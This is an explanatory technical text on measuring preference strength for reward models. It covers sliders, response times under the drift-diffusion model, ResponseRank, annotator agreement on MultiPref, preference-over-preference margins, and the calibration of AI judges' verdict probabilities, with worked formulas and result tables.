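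Wilde and colleagues assume that the slider's position is proportional to the reward gap up to a limit, beyond which the slider stays at the end. The limit varies from person to person. If one person reaches the end at a gap of 5 and another at a gap of 10, a gap of 2 moves the slider 40% of the way for the first person and 20% for the second. The algorithm estimates this limit together with the person's preferences, which corrects for one kind of response style. But all gaps beyond the limit produce the same slider position, whereas prices could still differ.

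In simulations of a driving task, sliders helped the algorithm learn people's preferences faster than a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". Wilde and colleagues then tested the method on a robot that served drinks, with 18 people in one experiment and 14 in another. After ten questions, the slider data predicted people's later slider answers better than the choices did. But in neither experiment did people rate the behaviour the robot learned from sliders significantly higher than the behaviour it learned from choices. They also found the sliders slightly harder to use and no more expressive.

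The task may have been too simple to show a visible improvement. The robot had to learn only a few preferences, such as which drink to bring and how fast to move, so ordinary choices may have been enough to find a good behaviour. A language model faces many more trade-offs, so numerical feedback could help more, but the scale would need to keep the same meaning across very different prompts.

A developer may not need a number for every comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding a relatively small amount of numerical feedback to ordinary votes can keep the worst-case loss within a constant factor. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons in one model, treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the model learns. In its simulations, splitting a fixed budget between the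 two formats worked better than using only one when the order of the best items mattered most and the algorithm concentrated its comparisons on those items. Annotators could vote on most pairs and put a price on only a few, although neither paper tested this with people's judgements of a language model's answers.

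## Response time, annotator agreement and AI judges' probabilities

Prices and sliders give annotators an extra task on every comparison. Developers can get other signals of preference strength without asking an extra question. Annotation software can record how long each choice took, and several votes on the same pair show how much annotators agreed. When the judge is a language model, developers can also read the probability it gave to each verdict.

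### Why close choices take longer

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, describes how a person chooses between two options, A and B. Evidence builds up as a running total that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option at a steady average rate, with random fluctuations. The person chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary and B if it reaches a lower one. De Martino and colleagues' race model of snack choices is similar, but it keeps a separate total for each option.

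Let v be the drift, which is larger when one option is much better, and let a be the distance from zero to each boundary. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 2av. The table shows both formulas with a equal to 1.

| Drift | Reward gap | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
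|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling the drift from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but roughly halves the response time. Ten votes would probably be unanimous in both cases, so response times could reveal a difference that the votes don't show.

A single response time is still a poor guide to the strength of a preference. When the drift is zero, the standard deviation of one decision time is about 0.8, nearly as large as the average. Times also depend on how careful a person is. At a drift of 1, a more careful person with boundaries at 2 takes 1.93 on average, compared with 0.76 for someone with boundaries at 1.

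The model measures drift relative to the random fluctuations, so a fast choice means the difference was easy to see. An annotator would spot an obvious spelling error quickly, perhaps more quickly than dangerous medical advice. Response time can therefore help when there are few votes, but like vote frequency, it is a weak measure of how much a difference matters.

### Rewards from choices and times

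Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. Dividing one formula by the other then shows that the average choice divided by the average time equals v / a, which gives a simple estimate of the drift v. With boundaries at 1, if everyone picks A, an average time of 0.5 implies a drift of 2, and an average time of 0.25 implies a drift of 4.

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this ratio in a system that tries to find a person's favourite option in a limited time by offering pairs of options. They calculated the ratio for each pair and fitted a linear model to the results. To test the system, they estimated each participant's drift and boundaries from three published datasets of choices and response times, then simulated further answers from those estimates. In all three datasets, the system picked the wrong favourite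 less often when it used response times as well as choices.

Response times helped mainly on pairs with a clear winner. On close pairs, they added little but did no harm. A system that used only choices and concentrated on close pairs, where choices are most informative, did worse than either of the other approaches. People answer close pairs slowly, and the system can't identify them in advance.

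Li and colleagues' method needs an average time for each pair, whereas most preference datasets record each pair once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by training a model to predict the average time, t, from the content of the pair. The obvious loss is then

(Y − vt)²

where Y is the choice, coded as 1 or −1, and v is the drift that the reward model predicts. But any error in t goes straight into v. Suppose the true drift is 2 and the true average time is 0.48, but the predicted time is 0.6. The average choice is 0.96, so the loss is lowest at a drift of 0.96 / 0.6, or about 1.6.

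Their corrected loss also uses the recorded time, T, and a rough first estimate of the drift, v₀, which can come from ordinary training on the choices:

(Y − (T − t)v₀ − vt)²

If v₀ is 1.8 in the same example, the loss is lowest at a drift of 1.96. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and v₀, so it is small when both estimates are roughly right. For linear reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are added.

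The corrected loss recovered rewards more accurately than choices alone in all their experiments, including one on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of AI-generated images. The researchers simulated both the choices and the response times in that experiment, using an existing reward model's scores as the true values. Li and colleagues based their simulated participants on real people's behaviour, but those participants also followed the drift-diffusion model exactly. Both papers therefore show how useful response times would be if annotators behaved as the model predicts.

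Response time may not indicate preference strength when annotators compare long answers. The recorded time includes reading time, which Sawarni and colleagues note may vary with the text. Li and colleagues point out that crowdworkers' attention can wander, which makes their times less reliable. An annotator who skims two essays and clicks at random would appear to have a very strong preference because they answered quickly.

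### Ranking comparisons within groups

ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method, makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times, and only within groups where that order is likely to reflect preference strength, such as one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length. It never compares a fast annotator's times with a slow one's. If an annotator took 20 seconds over one comparison in a group and 60 over another, the method treats the faster choice as the stronger preference, without assuming that it is three times as strong.

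The method then trains the reward model to put the reward gaps in the same order. It applies the Plackett-Luce formula for rankings to comparisons instead of single answers, so each comparison's score is its reward gap, the winner's reward minus the loser's. An imaginary item with a fixed score of zero goes at the bottom of every ranking. A comparison scores above this item only if its gap is positive, meaning the reward model gives the answer the annotator chose a higher reward than the other answer.

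Suppose an annotator made three choices, in 20, 35 and 60 seconds. If the reward model gives them gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5, the probability of the correct ranking is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 18%

and the loss is 1.70. If the gaps are 0.5, 1 and 2 instead, the model still agrees with all three choices, so the total Bradley-Terry loss is the same. But the fastest choice now has the smallest gap, the probability of the ranking falls to 3%, and the loss rises to 3.58.

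When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry, so a developer can mix comparisons that have a strength signal with others that don't. The signal can be anything that ranks an annotator's comparisons by strength, not just response time.

Many orderings of the gaps between items can together tightly constrain the sizes of those gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under certain conditions, the complete order of the differences between items determines the items' values, except for the unit and the zero point. The items must be varied enough to fill in the scale. Unlike ordinary votes, these rankings can also link different prompts, since a group may contain comparisons of both poems and programs. This link can be wrong if the signal used to rank the comparisons is poor. For example, an annotator may be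 faster on poems simply because they are shorter.

### Checking distances separately from order

A reward model can pick the better answer every time and still misjudge how much better it is. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 10. All three models in the table rank them correctly.

| Model's scores | Accuracy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 0.59 |
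| 0, 9, 10 | 100% | −0.32 |

The last column is Kaufmann and colleagues' Pearson distance correlation. Across pairs of items, it correlates the absolute difference between their true values with the absolute difference between their predicted scores. Doubling all the scores doesn't change it, so it can compare models whose scores have different units. A value of 0 means the model has learned nothing about distances, and 1 means it has learned them perfectly.

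Distance correlation ignores the direction of each difference, so a model with scores of 0, −1 and −10 would also get a perfect 1.00, even though it ranks every pair the wrong way round. Accuracy and distance correlation should therefore be reported together. Calibration error combines mistakes in the direction and size of differences in one number, and it also changes when the scores are rescaled.

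The measure needs true values, which real preference data lack. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset and treating its scores as the truth when testing models trained on less data. This would show whether a strength signal can replace extra votes, but it would miss errors that extra votes don't correct, such as equally large score gaps for a spelling error and a medical error.

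In simulations, the researchers could use the true values directly. They trained small reward models on 50 comparisons from simulated annotators who worked at different speeds, and repeated this 100 times. One set of annotators followed the drift-diffusion model. Another voted according to the Bradley-Terry model, and their response times were generated separately, with shorter times on average for larger differences in value.

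| Training method | Drift-diffusion: accuracy | Distance correlation | Bradley-Terry votes: accuracy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 76.3% | 0.50 | 76.9% | 0.53 |
| ResponseRank | 77.7% | 0.56 | 80.8% | 0.68 |
| ResponseRank without groups | 69.9% | 0.33 | 71.0% | 0.38 |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 67.2% | 0.23 | 67.3% | 0.26 |

ResponseRank improved distances more than accuracy, at least with Bradley-Terry votes. Response times had to be ranked within groups, because ranking everyone's together was worse than ignoring them. The improvement was smallest with the drift-diffusion annotators, whose times were noisier. Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model to describe real decisions, so those results may better indicate how much human response times would help.

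### Three signals on real comparisons

Kaufmann and colleagues then tested the method on MultiPref, which has four votes on each of 10,461 pairs of answers, cast by 227 annotators. The dataset records how long each annotator took and whether they called their preference clear or slight. To imitate ordinary preference data, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen vote per pair. They took the strength signal from either the response time, the stated strength, or the agreement among all four annotators. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with 30 random seeds and tested them on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

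| Strength signal | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Annotator agreement | 80.0 | 55.6 |

On RewardBench 2, agreement raised the score by 3.0 points. Stated strength raised it by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Response time lowered it by 5.4 points, leaving the reward model about as accurate as one trained on a random order.

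Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotation task made response time a poor signal of preference strength. Annotators also had to judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, state the strength of their preference and justify it, and the recorded time covered all of this. For a typical annotator, time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. When only texts of similar length were compared, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05, probably because longer texts took more time and annotators agreed slightly less about them. The result is strong evidence against using total task time to measure preference strength, but timing only the choice in a simpler task might work better.

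The researchers point to noise in people's reports and the small number of grades as possible reasons for the weaker results with stated strength. With only "clear" and "slight", a ranking could contain at most two comparisons, and a third of comparisons had no partner with the other grade. Rankings by agreement contained 4.6 comparisons on average. In a separate test, agreement was more useful with longer rankings, so part of its advantage over stated strength may come from having more levels. Agreement beat ordinary training even when rankings contained only two comparisons.

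The agreement score also includes stated strength. A clear vote counts as 1 and a slight vote as 0.5, votes for the other answer are negative, and the score is the absolute value of the average. Four slight votes for the same answer therefore score 0.5, as do three clear votes for one answer and one clear vote for the other, so the method treats a unanimous preference and a divided one as equally strong. Changing the value of a slight vote to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference to the results. No version counted slight and clear votes equally, however, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

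Kaufmann and colleagues also tried turning the agreement score into a soft label by halving it and adding 0.5. This raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. They take this as a sign that soft labels are hard to use well, but the conversion may also be partly responsible. It turns a score of 0.5 into a soft label of 0.75, which is right for a three-to-one split but too low for four slight votes on the same side. ResponseRank avoids this problem because it doesn't turn the score into a probability.

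MultiPref has no true values, so none of these results directly measures distances. RewardBench 2's Ties category is a partial exception because it includes questions with several equally good answers, which a reward model needs to score close together. Agreement improved results in this category, as well as in safety and mathematics.

### What agreement costs

Measuring agreement requires more than one annotator per pair, though they don't have to answer an extra question. Kaufmann and colleagues report that a reward model trained with agreement matched ordinary training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. But each of those pairs had four votes, so the model used nearly three times as many votes as ordinary training.

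Their results for smaller training sets allow a comparison with equal numbers of votes. A developer could collect one vote on every pair in the full training set, or four votes each on a quarter of the pairs. Ordinary training on the full set scored 52.6 on RewardBench 2, while training with agreement scored 37.7 using 20% of the pairs and 41.2 using 30%. Covering more pairs was therefore much better than collecting more votes per pair, which supports OpenAI's choice in its summarization study.

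This comparison is biased somewhat against using agreement, because the smaller sets also meant fewer training steps. The benefit of adding pairs was also shrinking, as ordinary training gained only one point when the set grew from 80% to 100% of its full size. A developer who has run out of useful new pairs might do better to collect second and third votes on existing pairs.

Collecting extra votes on only some pairs would reduce the cost, but probably also the benefit. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed the strength signal from about three-quarters of the data, the improvement on RewardBench 2 disappeared. Adding noise by shuffling half of the agreement scores made the method worse than ordinary training when it used full-length rankings, but did much less harm with rankings of two.

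### Asking which preference is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two comparisons, such as A over B and C over D, and asking which preference is stronger, instead of inferring this from response times or votes. The annotator doesn't have to put a number on either preference or decide where "better" ends and "much better" begins.

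The answer becomes a margin. If s is the reward gap of the stronger preference and w is the gap of the weaker one, the loss is

−log σ(s − w)

This is Llama 2's margin loss, except that the margin is the reward model's own gap for the weaker preference instead of a number chosen by the developer. If that gap is currently 1.5, the stronger preference gets a margin of 1.5. Training treats w as fixed during each update, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by shrinking w until the model ranked C and D in the wrong order. Chittepu and colleagues apply the loss to DPO. To keep training stable, they also had to limit the size of the margins and calculate them from a slowly changing copy of the model.

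They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, one version of the method picked the better answer about 8 percentage points more often than the best alternative. The alternatives included ordinary DPO, DPO with a margin of 1 on every pair, a scaled loss, and DPO with the exact score differences as margins. These comparisons are more informative than Meta's for Llama 2 because they include a fixed margin.

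Results depended on which preferences were compared. The most accurate version compared each preference with two weaker ones. Another version compared preferences at random, so strong ones were more often the stronger of the two, and the very weakest never was. This version was less accurate on close pairs but more accurate on clear ones. Its reward gaps also correlated most strongly with the true score differences, and it had the best overall RewardBench score. The two versions show that a model can gain accuracy by getting more close pairs right while becoming worse at the comparisons where more is at stake.

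Finding two weaker partners for each preference would be expensive with human annotators. A preference stronger than only 5% of the others would need about 40 random comparisons to find two. In this experiment, the researchers used the UltraFeedback scores to work out which preference was stronger. The experiment therefore shows that the loss can make good use of accurate comparisons, as Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with simulated values did for prices. It doesn't show how consistently people can say which of two preferences is stronger.

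"Stronger" is as ambiguous as "much better", since an annotator could take it to mean more certain or more important. A developer interested in trade-offs between prompts could ask annotators which improvement matters more.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, ask a question that is closer to confidence. People see two pairs of clips of a robot or other agent at work, say which pair is easier to tell apart, and then judge only that pair, which spares them the harder judgement. Their choice of pair is a reasonable signal of strength where larger differences are easier to see. *CLARIFY* (2025) found some evidence of this in similar tasks, where people could distinguish more pairs, and chose correctly more often, as the difference between the clips' true scores grew. The choice may be a worse signal for text, because an annotator might find a spelling error in one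 pair easier to see than bad medical advice in the other, and so never judge the medical advice.

### Probabilities from an AI judge

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human annotators. A judge reads a prompt and two answers and outputs a verdict, "A" or "B". It first assigns a probability to each verdict, which a developer with access to the model's internals can record without extra computation. The developer could use a 95% probability for A directly as a soft label, or convert it to a reward gap of about 2.9.

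*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these probabilities predict whether the judge is right. It used the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two verdicts, which is the size of that reward gap. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, rose steadily with this difference on a general preference dataset and on separate sets of code and mathematics comparisons.

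Zhu and colleagues used this difference to decide when the judge should reason further. If the difference is at least 5 (a probability of at least 99.3%), the judge's immediate verdict is final. Otherwise, the judge writes out its reasoning and gives a second verdict. To train the judge to correct itself, they started it from both possible first verdicts on every training pair and rewarded it only if its final verdict was right.

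| When the judge reasons | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| When the difference is below 5 | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Always | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Using reasoning only when the judge was unsure gave about 70% of the improvement from always using it. The judge's probabilities are therefore good enough to separate easy comparisons from hard ones. Like people's confidence ratings, though, they could do this and still be badly calibrated.

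Zhu and colleagues also checked the verdicts against a single correct label for each pair, which doesn't test how well a judge predicts the split among annotators. On MultiPref's question about gold and silver necklaces, for example, a judge might give a 95% probability that the longer answer is better while annotators split six to four. Using the judge's probability as a soft label would then give a reward gap of 2.9, instead of the 0.4 that matches the annotators' split. A developer could instead prompt the judge for a confidence percentage, but would have to check that number in the same way.

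Checking an AI judge's calibration requires only one human vote per pair. If the judge gives a set of verdicts a probability of 85% but human votes agree with only 70% of them, the developer can lower those soft labels to 70%.

A judge can pass this test without identifying the pairs on which annotators disagree. Suppose it gives a probability of 85% on each of 100 pairs, and 85% of human votes agree with it. Annotators may have split 85 to 15 on every pair, which would make 0.85 the right soft label for each. But they may instead have been unanimous on every pair, with the judge right on 85 and wrong on 15. A soft label of 0.85 would then be too low for the 85 pairs and would favour the wrong answer on the other 15. The two cases look the same with one vote per pair, so a developer would need several votes on at least a sample of pairs to tell them apart.
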